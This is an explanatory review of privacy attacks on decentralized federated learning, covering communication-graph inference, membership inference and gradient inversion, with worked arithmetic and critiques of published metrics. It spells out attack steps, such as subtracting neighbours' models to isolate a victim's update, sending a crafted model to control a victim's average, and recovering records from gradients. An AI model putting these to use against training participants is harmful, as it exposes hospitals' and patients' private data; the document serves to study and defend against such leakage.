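# Defences against structural and membership leakage in decentralized federated learning, and their limits

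## How training without a server works and what participants can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several parties that will not hand it over. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and shares the updated copy instead of the records. Usually, a central server collects the copies, averages them and sends the average back. Decentralized federated learning has no server. Each participant exchanges models directly with a few others and does its own averaging. A common example is a group of hospitals that want a joint diagnostic model. No machine has to communicate with all the others, and training can continue if any one of them fails.

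Advocates of decentralized training also used to count privacy among its benefits. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, found that some papers claimed this benefit without evidence and others gave no privacy argument. They concluded that decentralization instead weakens privacy, because removing the server lets every participant examine other participants' models. From what it receives, a participant may work out who exchanges models with whom, what sort of data another participant holds, or whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Proposed defences range from random noise to cryptographic protocols, and how well each one works depends on who the attacker is and what they are trying to learn.

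### One round of training

The standard algorithm is decentralized parallel stochastic gradient descent, or D-PSGD. Its participants are nodes, each with its own data and its own copy of the model. Two nodes that exchange models are neighbours, and the links between neighbours form the communication graph. Every node starts from the same model. In each round, a node takes a small random batch of its records and adjusts its model in the direction that lowers the error on them. It then sends the adjusted model to its neighbours, receives theirs, and averages them with its own. *Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Even and colleagues, 2024) allows several training steps before each exchange but keeps the same order.

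Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, write the two halves of the round as two equations, which combine into one:

X(t+1) = W (X(t) + ΔX(t))

Here t is the round number. X(t) is a table with one row for each of the n nodes and one column for each of the model's d parameters (the numbers that make it up). ΔX(t) has the same shape and holds the local updates. Its row i is the change that training made at node i. In the simplest case, this change is the gradient of the error (the direction of steepest increase) times minus the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. W is the n-by-n mixing matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the weight that node i gives to node j's model, and it is zero when no link runs from j to i. The pattern of zeros in W therefore gives the communication graph.

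The bracket contains the models after local training and before averaging. In plain D-PSGD, nodes send each other these models, and most of the privacy problems come from this exchange.

Take four nodes in a ring, each of which gives a weight of one third to itself and to each of its two neighbours:

```
       1/3  1/3   0   1/3
W  =   1/3  1/3  1/3   0
        0   1/3  1/3  1/3
       1/3   0   1/3  1/3
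```

Suppose the model is a single number and all four nodes start at 1.

| Node | Start | Local update | Sends | Receives | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +8 | 9 | 0 from node 2, 3 from node 4 | (9 + 0 + 3) / 3 = 4 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 9 from node 1, 6 from node 3 | (0 + 9 + 6) / 3 = 5 |
| 3 | 1 | +5 | 6 | 0 from node 2, 3 from node 4 | (6 + 0 + 3) / 3 = 3 |
| 4 | 1 | +2 | 3 | 6 from node 3, 9 from node 1 | (3 + 6 + 9) / 3 = 6 |

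The mean of the four models is 4.5 both before and after averaging, because every column of W adds up to one. The rows do too, which makes W doubly stochastic. Averaging also brings the models closer together, narrowing their range from 0–9 to 3–6. According to Yu and colleagues, most work on the subject assumes a condition that guarantees this. When 1/n is subtracted from every entry of W, the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix must all be below one in absolute value. The largest absolute value limits how much disagreement can persist from round to round. On this ring it is one third, so each averaging step cuts the disagreement to a third.

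Many implementations simply average over each node's neighbours. If some nodes have more neighbours than others, the rows of W still add up to one but the columns do not, and the common model gives more weight to the well-connected nodes.

With a server and all four nodes taking part, node 1 would have received only the mean, 4.5. On the ring, it receives 0 and 3 and knows which neighbour sent each. It also knows that every node started at 1, so it can subtract 1 from each value to get its neighbours' exact updates, −1 and +2.

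Node 3 has no link to node 1, so its influence reaches node 1 only in the next round, after nodes 2 and 4 have mixed it into their own models. The influence weakens with distance. Pasquini and colleagues work out a chain of nodes in which the fifth node's update reaches the first with 1/54 of its original weight. Even a weakened update may still be recoverable. If node 2 skips its training in the second round, it sends its 5 unchanged. Node 1 knows that this 5 is the average of its own 9, node 2's earlier 0 and node 3's model, so it can calculate node 3's model as 3 × 5 − 9 − 0 = 6. *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) builds an attack on this arithmetic. The attack is harder in real training because each round adds new unknowns, and the attacker has to assume that gradients change slowly.

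### Who is watching

Most of the literature assumes an honest-but-curious node, which follows the protocol while its operator studies everything it receives. Such nodes may also collude by pooling what they have received. The third kind of observer runs the network that carries the messages but takes no part in the training.

| Observer | Models | Messages | Identities and links |
|---|---|---|---|
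| One curious node | Its neighbours' models before averaging; its own before and after | Time and size of those it sends and receives | Its own neighbours and its own row of W |
| Colluding nodes | The same, for all neighbours of the group | The same, pooled | The group's rows of W, pooled |
| Network operator | None, if the nodes encrypt them | Sender, receiver, time and size of all that cross its network | Network addresses, and every link that crosses its network |

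The top row describes plain D-PSGD. If the neighbours run secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals a weighted sum of models but no individual model, a curious node sees only the averaged result. A node may also know less about its neighbours. Yu and colleagues distinguish protocols in which a node knows exactly who its neighbours are, only how many it has, or neither.

On the four-node ring, any two colluding nodes have the other two as neighbours, so together they receive every model in the federation. On larger graphs, the number of models that colluding nodes collect grows with the number of rounds. For example, two nodes with six neighbours between them collect 600 models in 100 rounds. El Mrini and colleagues assume that colluding nodes share everything, even where the communication graph has no link between them, while Biswas and colleagues assume that nodes do not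 collude. Neither assumption is wrong, but testing a defence only against single nodes does not show that it protects against colluding groups.

A node can read the messages it receives, but the operator normally sees only encrypted traffic, because nodes use TLS, the protocol that also secures web pages. *Privacy-preserving Chunk Scheduling in a BitTorrent Implementation of Federated Learning* (2026) states in its threat model that such channels protect the contents of messages but not their endpoints, timing or volume. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) lists the direction of packets and the gaps between them as visible too, and uses such traces to identify which type of model a server-based federation is training. One round on the ring produces eight messages, and a log of them reveals all four links, while node 1 knows directly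 of only two.

Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025), in *Network Structures as an Attack Surface*, argue that the log can reveal information about the data. Using entries that give a sender, a receiver and a time, they count how often each pair was in contact and group the nodes by these counts. They reason that nodes with similar data agree sooner and then communicate less. This works only if nodes may stop communicating once they agree. In plain D-PSGD, every link carries messages of the same size in every round, so the counts reveal little beyond the graph, although the timing may still hint at how long a node spent on local training. The paper also considers an observer who can read the size of the model updates in transit, but concedes that full encryption would prevent this.

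### Four things to hide

The communication graph is private information about which participants, such as hospitals, exchange models with each other. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *From Models to Network Topologies*, treat a node's model and its links as separate assets because an attacker may have one without the other.

A node's behaviour and data profile are properties of the participant as a whole. Rangwala and colleagues target the mix of classes in a node's data, and in particular which nodes hold sensitive classes. If the classes are diagnoses, the profile might show that one hospital treats an unusual number of patients with a certain infection. That could hurt the hospital even if nobody can identify any patient. A node's behaviour includes how often and when it communicates.

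In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, or something close to it, and wants to know whether it was in a node's training data. The simplest attacks use the model's loss, which measures its error on a given record, because a model tends to make smaller errors on records it trained on. If a federation trains only on patients with one disease, an attacker who confirms that a person's record was in the data learns that person's diagnosis.

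A node's participation in the federation is usually not secret. Biswas and colleagues design for permissioned networks, which admit only members with verified identities, because enterprises commonly deploy decentralized learning this way. They also use hospitals as an example. El Mrini and colleagues observe that collaborations between university hospitals are typically public knowledge, and that the US securities regulator requires financial institutions to disclose their ties. A hospital consortium has probably announced its members, so hiding whether a hospital takes part would protect little. Hiding participation matters more in open networks, where participants can join without giving a name.

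A public list of members does not reveal which members are linked. Ten named hospitals, for example, form 45 pairs that could each be linked or not, so there are more than 35 trillion possible graphs.

### What the graph is good for

Feng and colleagues call the graph a critical asset, mainly for security reasons. An attacker who knows the graph can identify the central nodes, and so choose where to feed in corrupted models (poisoning) or which machines to flood with traffic until they drop out (denial of service).

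Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, measured how much knowledge of the graph helps an attacker. They placed poisoning nodes in simulated networks at random (which takes no knowledge of the graph), at the most central positions, as far apart as possible, or by a mixture that weighs distance against centrality. The mixture did the most damage on most of the graphs, typically by 14.5 to 46.2 percent and in some cases by far more. Choosing the most central nodes worked well on small graphs but less reliably on larger ones, because central nodes often sit close together and their influence overlaps. An attacker therefore gains more from knowing the whole graph than from a ranking of its important nodes. The nodes trained with a more elaborate averaging rule than D-PSGD, so the percentages may not carry over.

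A curious participant can also use the graph to work out which positions would reveal more. When El Mrini and colleagues compared attackers in different positions, the number of neighbours an attacker had correlated at 0.94 with the share of other nodes whose data it could reconstruct. Their attack also needs W as an input. The links themselves can be sensitive, since they may reflect partnerships, referral routes or an organisation's internal departments.

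El Mrini and colleagues think it is unsafe to assume that the graph stays hidden from the nodes. A node must know its own row of W to do its averaging, and nodes can infer more from the rules that W has to obey. If nodes 1 and 2 on the ring collude by pooling their rows, and know that every non-zero weight is one third, they can discover the link between nodes 3 and 4, which involves neither of them. Node 3 has no link to node 1, and it gives a third to node 2 and a third to itself. Its row must add up to one, so the remaining third can only go to node 4. This would be much harder on a large, irregular graph with secret weights, but a defence for training records should not depend on a secret graph.

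### Epsilon, AUC and F1

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about a randomised procedure. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as a technology that "quantifies privacy risk to individuals" whose information is in a dataset. A procedure f satisfies it with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

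Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Neighbouring datasets differ by one record or, in a stricter version, by everything one node holds. The guarantee covers all possible pairs of neighbouring datasets, as the online explainer *ε-Differential Privacy* stresses, so it does not depend on what the real data look like. The δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the bound.

Suppose a node must report whether it holds a certain patient's record, and it tells the truth with probability 3/4 and lies otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely when the node holds the record as when it does not, so e^ε is 3, ε is about 1.1, and δ is zero. An observer who starts at even odds can become at most 75 percent sure, whatever it computes from the answer. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, and the same observer could in principle become 99.97 percent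 sure. An actual attack may fall far short of that, but the guarantee no longer rules it out.

AUC and F1 are scores for attacks. A membership attack usually gives each record a number, with higher numbers for records it takes to be members. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher number than a randomly chosen non-member. Suppose two members get 0.9 and 0.6, and two non-members get 0.7 and 0.2. The member has the higher number in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. AUC covers all thresholds at once, which is convenient but can hide an attack that works on only a few members. If an attack identifies 2 percent of the members with certainty and guesses about everyone else, its AUC is 0.51, close to guessing, even though it has exposed those 2 percent.

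F1 applies when the attacker gives a yes-or-no answer for each pair of nodes. It is twice the product of precision (the share of claimed links that are real) and recall (the share of real links that the attacker claimed), divided by their sum. In the four-node ring, four of the six pairs are linked. An attacker who claims four links and gets three right has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.75.

An attacker who knows nothing and declares all six pairs linked does better, with a precision of 4/6, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8. Its AUC is 0.5, because it cannot tell one pair from another. Similarly, in the results of Feng and colleagues, one of the simple comparison methods has an average F1 of 0.804 on several datasets with an AUC of exactly 0.500. An F1 for graph inference is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the pairs are really linked.

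## How the communication graph is inferred from models

A node initially knows only its own links. It can sometimes infer other links from the models, because each averaging step mixes part of a node's model into only its neighbours' models.

In a simple example, three nodes are connected in a line, with node 2 in the middle, and each node averages its own model equally with its neighbours' models. The models start as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and no node trains. After one averaging step, node 1's model is (1/2, 1/2, 0). Only node 3's model started with a nonzero third number, so the zero shows that node 1 has no link to node 3. Node 2 now has (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and node 3 has (0, 1/2, 1/2). Stacked as rows, these three models are the mixing matrix W, which reveals the whole graph.

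The zero lasts for only one round. The table below compares node 1's model with the other two by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two models point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Averaging steps | Node 1's model | Similarity to node 2 (linked) | Similarity to node 3 (not linked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 2 | (5/12, 5/12, 2/12) | 0.96 | 0.83 |
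| 3 | (25/72, 31/72, 16/72) | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The linked pair stays more similar, but the difference shrinks quickly. With enough steps, all three nodes would hold (2/7, 3/7, 2/7), and comparing them would not show which nodes are linked.

Feng and colleagues argue that the influence of the starting models fades because every eigenvalue of the averaging matrix is below one in absolute value. That cannot be right for a matrix whose rows sum to one, because such a matrix always has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Instead, the differences between the nodes fade, and those differences reveal the graph.

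### Solving for W

An attacker does not need such convenient starting models. Without training, the models after a step are W times the models before it, so an attacker who has both can solve for W. Li, He and Dimarogonas (2025), in *Resistant Topology Inference in Consensus Networks*, give the standard estimate. They collect the nodes' values at successive steps in a table X_a, and the values one step later in a table X_b. Then

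Ŵ = X_b X_a†

where X_a† is the pseudo-inverse of X_a. This is ordinary least-squares regression, and it picks the W that leaves the smallest total squared error. In their setting each node holds a single number, so the attacker has to watch at least as many steps as there are nodes. A machine-learning model has thousands of parameters or more, and each of them supplies its own column, so in principle one round could be enough.

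The columns must also differ enough from each other. On the ring of four nodes described earlier, the models before averaging were 9, 0, 6 and 3, and node 1 ended up with 4. Weighting 9, 0 and 3 by one third each gives 4, but so does weighting 0 by one sixth, 6 by one half and 3 by one third, which would mean a link between nodes 1 and 3 that does not exist. An attacker with only this one parameter cannot tell which weights are correct. With four parameters that vary independently across the nodes, only the true weights fit.

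At the start of D-PSGD, every node has the same model, so the columns do not vary and averaging gives the same result whatever W is. Local training creates the differences that make it possible to infer the graph, but it also interferes with the regression.

### Training, unseen nodes and missing rounds

A node sends its model after training, so the attacker sees Y(t) = X(t) + ΔX(t). These models follow

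Y(t+1) = W Y(t) + ΔX(t+1)

and the attacker does not know the last term. Suppose that after the first averaging step on the line, training moves node 1's model from (1/2, 1/2, 0) to (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The regression then gives node 3 a weight of 0.1 in node 1's row, and the attacker has to decide whether this is a weak link or a product of training.

*Graph Learning Under Partial Observability* (Matta, Santos and Sayed, 2019) surveys work on the same equation in networks that process streams of signals. The solution there is A = R₁R₀⁻¹, where A is the mixing matrix, R₀ is the covariance between the nodes' values at one moment, and R₁ is the covariance between their values at one moment and the moment before. R₀ alone is not enough to identify the links, because two nodes linked only through a third also move together. The formula relies on the survey's assumption that the new input at each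 step has a mean of zero and is independent across nodes and over time, so that it averages out. Model updates are unlikely to meet this assumption, because nodes with similar data move in similar directions and each node's update depends on the model it has just averaged. Watching more rounds therefore may not remove the error.

Jiao, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Topology Inference for Multi-agent Cooperation under Unmeasurable Latent Input*, infer the communication graph without prior knowledge of the input. If the input is the same at every step, they can filter it out, because a constant cancels when one observation is subtracted from the next. If it varies, they estimate it iteratively, but the observer must start watching before the input begins. D-PSGD has no such input-free period, because nodes train before they first average.

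Unseen nodes cause a different error. *Graph Learning over Partially Observed Diffusion Networks* (2019) shows that when an attacker applies the formula only to the nodes it can see, the estimate equals the true weights among those nodes plus an error term. This term sums the contributions of routes that connect observed nodes through hidden ones. Because the weights are never negative, it can only raise the estimate, so hidden nodes tend to produce false links. An attacker who sees nodes 1 and 3 on the line but not node 2 will overestimate the weight between 1 and 3.

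According to Matta and colleagues, the links among the visible nodes can still be recovered on large random graphs where all nodes have roughly the same number of neighbours and spread their weights evenly, because real links then stand out from the error. In a simulation in *Topology Inference over Networks with Nonlinear Coupling* (2019), an estimator given data from 10 of 50 nodes reconstructed the links among those 10. A star, in which one hub has all the links, is far from meeting these conditions.

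An attacker who misses rounds can infer links that don't exist. One who saves the models only every other round fits W² instead of W. For the three-node line, the first row of W² is (5/12, 5/12, 2/12), so nodes 1 and 3 appear to be linked. If the links change during training, there is no single W to fit.

### An attack on trained models

Feng and colleagues (ECAI 2025) check whether each pair of nodes' models resemble each other in the way that linked nodes' models do, rather than trying to solve for W. Expanding the equation for Y back several rounds shows why this can work. The model a node sends contains its own latest update in full, its neighbours' updates from the round before, weighted by W, and older updates from further away, weighted by higher powers of W. Linked nodes therefore have more recent training in common.

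Their attacker is a participant in the federation who does not interfere with the protocol. They define five scenarios by what this attacker has.

| Scenario | Models | Training data | Links | Signal | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | All | Some | Relative loss | EDGEPRE |
| 2 | All | None | Some | Cosine similarity | EDGEPRE |
| 3 | All | All | None | Relative loss | INFERGAT |
| 4 | All | None | None | Cosine similarity | INFERGAT |
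| 5 | Some | None | None | Not tested | Not tested |

An attacker can use six signals to infer whether two nodes are linked. Relative loss is the error that node i's model makes on node j's data, which tends to be lower when the nodes are linked because node j's training has gone into node i's model. Relative entropy measures how uncertain the model is about those data, and relative sensitivity measures how much its predictions change when the inputs change slightly. An attacker without data can still compute the other three signals, which are cosine similarity, Euclidean similarity (which rises as the distance between two models shrinks) and curvature divergence (which compares how the two models changed since the last round).

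Relative loss and cosine similarity separated linked from unlinked pairs best, and Feng and colleagues report no overlap between the two groups for cosine similarity. Gao (2024) rated cosine similarity less highly in *Novel Topology Inference Attacks on DFL*, an earlier master's thesis from the same project, because the values for all the nodes were very close together. Both observations can be true, since a small gap is still usable if nothing else moves the values by more than that. On the three-node line, for example, the similarities after three steps were 0.99 and 0.96.

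EDGEPRE needs some known links. For each pair of nodes whose link status the attacker knows, it joins the two nodes' signal values into one list and feeds it to a small neural network, which learns to output the probability of a link. The attacker then applies the network to all the other pairs.

INFERGAT uses a graph attention network, a type of neural network that lets each node weigh information from other nodes, to condense each node's signals into a short vector. A second network turns each pair of vectors into a link strength. Training adjusts these strengths to match the original table of signals as closely as possible. Because INFERGAT does not train on known links, it can only work if linked pairs already stand out in the signals.

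Feng and colleagues tested the attack on five image datasets (MNIST, FMNIST, CIFAR10, SVHN and ImageNet10) and one malware dataset. The synthetic graphs had 10, 20 or 30 nodes and were rings, stars, or random graphs in which each pair of nodes had a 30, 50 or 70 percent chance of a link. They also used 27 real graphs with 11 to 87 nodes, taken from research networks and internet providers' backbones. These graphs map communication infrastructure, and a graph of which hospitals exchange models might look quite different.

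The attack reached an F1 of about 0.85 to 0.89 when it used the models, the data and some of the links. With the models alone, it reached an F1 of about 0.59 to 0.67 and an AUC of about 0.76 to 0.81.

Star graphs were easy to infer, since their outer nodes have only the hub in common. Dense graphs were harder to infer for an attacker who had the data and some links, because frequent mixing makes all the models alike. When the nodes trained for 10 passes over their data per round instead of 3, the attack's success rose on every graph tested, apparently because the models fitted their own node's data more closely. The main experiments spread the data evenly across the nodes. Success fell when the data were spread very unevenly, which the paper treats as a possible mitigation.

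### How much of the score is guessing

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that a classifier with no information maximizes its expected F1 by labelling everything positive, which gives a score of 2b/(1+b), where b is the share of positives. For graph inference, b is the share of pairs that are linked, and it varies widely between the test graphs. The real graph DFN-GWIN has 11 nodes and links 47 of its 55 pairs, so labelling every pair as linked scores 0.92. On GERMANY50, which links 88 of its 1,225 pairs, the same guess scores 0.13.

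The table shows average F1 scores on CIFAR10 by network size, from an earlier version of the paper by Feng and colleagues. The last column is roughly the F1 score an attacker would get by labelling every pair of nodes as linked, averaged over the five synthetic graphs of each size.

| Nodes | Models, data, some links | Models, some links | Models, data | Models only | Every pair called linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
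| 10 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

With 10 nodes, an attacker with only the models scores 0.30 above the blind guess. With 30 nodes the margin is 0.11, and the scores vary a lot from graph to graph (standard deviation 0.21). On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an attacker with the models and data of 30 nodes scored 0.44, barely better than guessing. The table also suggests that having the nodes' data helps more than knowing some of the links.

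The comparison method described earlier, with an F1 of 0.804 and an AUC of 0.500, is logistic regression and comes from the final version of the paper. It does no better than guessing, but its F1 is only 0.05 to 0.09 below the best attack's. Its F1 is also well above that of the models-only attack, which does better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.81. Ranking by F1 alone would therefore wrongly place logistic regression above the models-only attack.

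It is unclear how logistic regression got an F1 of 0.80. Under the standard definition of F1, which Gao also uses, a blind guess reaches that score only if about two thirds of the pairs are linked, and most of the test graphs are much sparser. The reported F1 may instead average a score for links with a score for non-links, weighted by how common each is. Calling every pair unlinked would then score 0.80 on a graph where about 14 percent of pairs are linked. If the earlier version also scored its attacks this way, the last column of the table is too low and the attacks' real margin is smaller.

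AUC does not depend on the share of linked pairs, which makes it the safer of the two measures, but it can make an attack on a sparse graph look more accurate than it is. On GERMANY50, an attack with an AUC of 0.8 might find 70 of the 88 links while flagging a fifth of the unlinked pairs. That would be 227 false positives, so only about one in four flagged pairs would be linked.

### Who would have every model

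In all four tested scenarios, the attacker has every node's model. In D-PSGD, however, a node receives only its neighbours' models. On a ring of 30 nodes, it would take 10 evenly spaced colluding nodes to collect every model, and together they would already know 20 of the 30 links from their own connections. The hub of a star receives every model but already knows every link. The scenarios better fit an outsider who obtains saved copies of all the models.

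The scenarios with training data are even less plausible. They assume that the attacker has every node's dataset, which federated learning is meant to keep private. Such an attacker could still use the graph to plan sabotage, but the worst of the privacy loss has already happened. For leakage to a curious participant, the scores from the scenarios with models alone are more relevant, although those scenarios also assume too much access.

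Feng and colleagues left scenario 5, in which the attacker has only a partial view, for future work. They reason that an attacker who does not know the number of nodes or links cannot reconstruct the whole graph. However, a single curious node may only want to know whether two of its neighbours are linked to each other, and it can compute the cosine similarity of their models because it has both. The work on partly observed networks suggests that such an attack is sometimes feasible, at least when the dynamics are simpler than those of training. The published scores do not measure how well it would work against D-PSGD.

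## What neighbours learn about training records

A curious node can investigate its neighbours' training records using the same models that reveal links. In plain D-PSGD, each neighbour sends its model straight after training on its own data, and the curious node can keep a copy from every round.

### Testing a single record

Suppose a neighbour has trained its model to tell tumours from healthy tissue, and the attacker has a scan labelled "tumour" that may have been in the neighbour's training data. The attacker runs the model on the scan. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.98, the loss is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02. For a similar scan that the model never trained on, the probability might be 0.7 and the loss 0.36. The attacker sets a threshold, say 0.1, and classifies any record with a lower loss as a member of the training set.

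Pasquini and colleagues use a variant of this test, with label-informed entropy in place of the loss. Ordinary entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability across the labels, so it is low for any confident prediction, even a wrong one. The label-informed version is low only when the model is confident in the correct label. They ran the test on equal numbers of training records and unseen records, chose the threshold that worked best, and reported the accuracy minus 0.5, so that random guessing scores zero. They chose a simple attack because it needs little computation, and they expect stronger attacks to raise the scores for both decentralized and server-based training without changing the difference much.

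In a linkability attack, the attacker tries to match an anonymous or altered model update to the node whose data produced it. In the simplest version, the attacker holds some data from each candidate node, computes the update's loss on each node's data, and picks the node with the lowest loss. Random guessing among ten equally likely candidates succeeds 10 percent of the time. The attack matters for defences that hide the sender or send a model in pieces, because an update may still fit its own node's data better than other nodes' data. It is unnecessary in plain D-PSGD, where every model comes from a known neighbour.

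### Why a neighbour sees more than a participant with a server

Pasquini and colleagues ran D-PSGD on three kinds of graph: a torus (a grid whose edges wrap around, so every node has four neighbours), random graphs where all nodes have the same number of neighbours, and a social network of 32 members with 5.74 neighbours each on average. They split an image dataset (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or STL10) randomly and equally among the nodes, and each node trained a ResNet20, a small image-recognition network. For comparison, they trained the same network with a server that averaged all the nodes' updates in every round. Each result is the average of 16 runs with a randomly chosen attacker.

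Decentralized learning and federated learning with a server progress at different speeds, so comparing them at the same round would be unfair. Pasquini and colleagues instead compared them at the same generalization error, the gap between accuracy on training data and on unseen data. The membership attack was more accurate on a neighbour's model than on the server's average, and this advantage faded only as the nodes' models became identical. Early in training, when the server's model had a generalization error near zero, it leaked almost nothing, but the decentralized nodes' models already leaked. The results are plotted as curves, with no single figure for the difference in attack accuracy.

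Pasquini and colleagues attribute this to two factors. One, which they call local generalization, is that a node's model fits its own data and its neighbours' data better than data held further away, because updates from distant nodes arrive late and diluted. In a chain of nodes, the first node's model had a higher loss on data from nodes further away. The leak also grew when they added nodes without adding links per node, and when nodes took several training steps between exchanges. The pattern held for a text task, classifying film reviews.

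System knowledge is their name for the other factor. A node receives several different models in each round, and it can use some of them to strip other nodes' contributions out of the rest. If k counts the attacker's own model and those of its neighbours, the attacker computes

isolated model = k × (victim's model) − (sum of the other k − 1 models)

If k is 3, the victim's model is the single number 4.3, and the other two models are both 4.0, then the isolated model is 3 × 4.3 − 8.0 = 4.9. The victim's deviation from the others grows from 0.3 to 0.9, which makes the influence of its records easier to detect. When the models are still far apart, the deviation reflects much more than the victim's latest training, and the subtraction magnifies all of it. In the experiments, the subtraction therefore helped late in training, while testing the received model directly worked better early on. An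 attacker can measure how far apart the models are and pick the better method.

An attacker linked to the victim and all of the victim's neighbours can recover the victim's exact update. The victim starts local training from the average of the models its neighbours sent in the previous round. The attacker has received the same models, so it can compute this average and subtract it from the model the victim sends to get the update. It can then run gradient inversion, which searches for input data that would produce the same gradient. Pasquini and colleagues rebuilt recognisable CIFAR-10 images this way from a batch of 16, and they say the result matches what a curious server could achieve.

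The attacker does not need to know who the victim's neighbours are. Using only two consecutive rounds, it can average different subsets of the previous round's models and keep the subset whose average is closest to the model the victim has just sent. This reveals the victim's links, so it is also a small graph inference attack.

An attacker that breaks the protocol can do more, such as choosing the model its victim ends up with after averaging. Suppose each model is a single number, and the victim is about to average its own model, 0, with a neighbour's, 6, and the attacker's. If the attacker knows both numbers, it can make the average 10 by sending 3 × 10 − 6 − 0 = 24. It can use this control to set parameters that make the victim's next update reveal more of the training data. Even when it had to rely on the previous round's models, the attacker controlled at least 98.7 percent of the victim's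 model. In a different attack, the attacker isolates the victim's contribution and sends it back, which pushes the victim to overfit its own records.

Pasquini and colleagues argue that reducing either of the two factors makes the other worse. Adding links weakens local generalization, and on graphs of 36 nodes, membership leakage fell as they raised the number of neighbours from 3 to 24. But each extra link also gives a curious node another model to subtract and makes that node more likely to see all of a victim's neighbours. Removing links has the opposite effect. Secure aggregation on a fully connected graph would protect nodes as well as a server that only releases averages. However, every node would then communicate as much as the server does, and colluding nodes may still be able to isolate a model by comparing sums. Rules that resist sabotage by limiting how far a neighbour can pull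 a node's model make each model lean even more towards local data. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that no graph protects honest nodes from a curious participant as well as server-based training does.

### Records from nodes the attacker has no link to

The attacks so far target neighbours. El Mrini and colleagues show that an attacker who knows W can also reach nodes much further away.

El Mrini and colleagues start with nodes that only average their values and do no training. Each message the attacker receives is then a known mixture of everyone's starting values, with weights taken from a row of the averaging matrix W or one of its powers. The attacker collects these rows in a table K and the messages in a list Y, and solves K X = Y for the starting values X. Because K depends only on W, the attacker can work out which nodes are exposed before training begins. The researchers suggest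 that organisers audit their networks with the same calculation.

The structure of the graph can prevent an attacker from recovering some nodes' values. Suppose the attacker's only neighbour has two other neighbours, which have the same weights and no further links. Every message the attacker receives then contains these two nodes' values in equal proportions, so the attacker can find their sum but not the separate values. A small change to the graph can remove this protection. In one of the paper's examples, half the nodes of a four-node graph are exposed, and adding a single node exposes all of them.

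During training, gradients change from round to round, so the attack treats each node's update as a fixed part g plus random variation. After subtracting the starting model and its own contributions, the attacker has approximately

Y(t) ≈ (I + W + W² + … + Wᵗ) g

where Y(t) holds the models that the other nodes send, I is the identity matrix, and W covers only the nodes that are not attackers. The attacker sees the rows of Y(t) that belong to its neighbours, and estimates g by least squares. Finally, it turns the gradients into records. For logistic regression, a simple classifier, this is exact when a node trains on one record. The gradient for the weights is the record times an error, and the gradient for the bias (a constant term) is the error alone, so dividing one by the other gives the record.

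El Mrini and colleagues placed an attacker at the end of a line of 31 nodes. With logistic regression on CIFAR-10, the attacker recovered informative images from nodes up to 28 steps away. With a small neural network on MNIST, its reconstructions were accurate for nodes up to 26 steps away. On a graph of 15 Florentine families linked by marriage, most nodes could reconstruct a large share of the others' images.

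The conditions strongly favoured the attacker. Each node held a single image, and the attack began when the model was close to its final state. The learning rates were 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, whereas Pasquini and colleagues started at 0.1 and cut the rate in steps to 10⁻⁴. At higher learning rates the gradients vary too much and the reconstruction fails. The results prove that distance in the graph does not guarantee privacy, but they do not show that a hospital training on thousands of records at an ordinary learning rate would be equally exposed.

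The attack needs W, so leaking the graph can also leak records. Organisers may unintentionally help the attacker, because they often use the spectral gap, a number that describes how quickly averaging spreads information, to decide how many averaging steps to run. El Mrini and colleagues cite an example in which a node infers other nodes' links from this number and its own links. However, their experiments give the attacker the exact W. If the attacker inferred W from models and included some false links, some of the equations would be wrong, and the experiments do not measure how much this would weaken the attack.

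### Does removing the server help?

Two papers with two authors in common dispute the conclusion of Pasquini and colleagues. Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, measure leakage by mutual information, which is zero when an observation tells the attacker nothing about a node's gradient and rises with what it reveals. With one curious party, they rank four arrangements from most to least leaky:

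1. a server that sees every gradient
2. plain decentralized training
3. decentralized training with secure aggregation
4. a server with secure aggregation

If every node is linked to every other, the first two are equal, and so are the last two. Ji and colleagues also ran gradient inversion on ten nodes that trained ResNet18 image classifiers, and the quality of the reconstructed images followed the same order.

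This ranking is largely consistent with the results of Pasquini and colleagues. Their server-based attacker is an ordinary participant who sees only the average, like the attacker in the last arrangement. In both papers, that attacker learns less than a curious node in plain decentralized training. The papers differ over which server-based observer to use for comparison. Ji and colleagues reasonably object that trusting the server is unrealistic, since the lack of a trustworthy server is a main reason to decentralize. But Pasquini and colleagues also consider a curious server. They find that a node matches the server's power over a victim only under certain conditions, such as having links to all of the victim's neighbours. On a sparse graph, a typical node would see less than a server.

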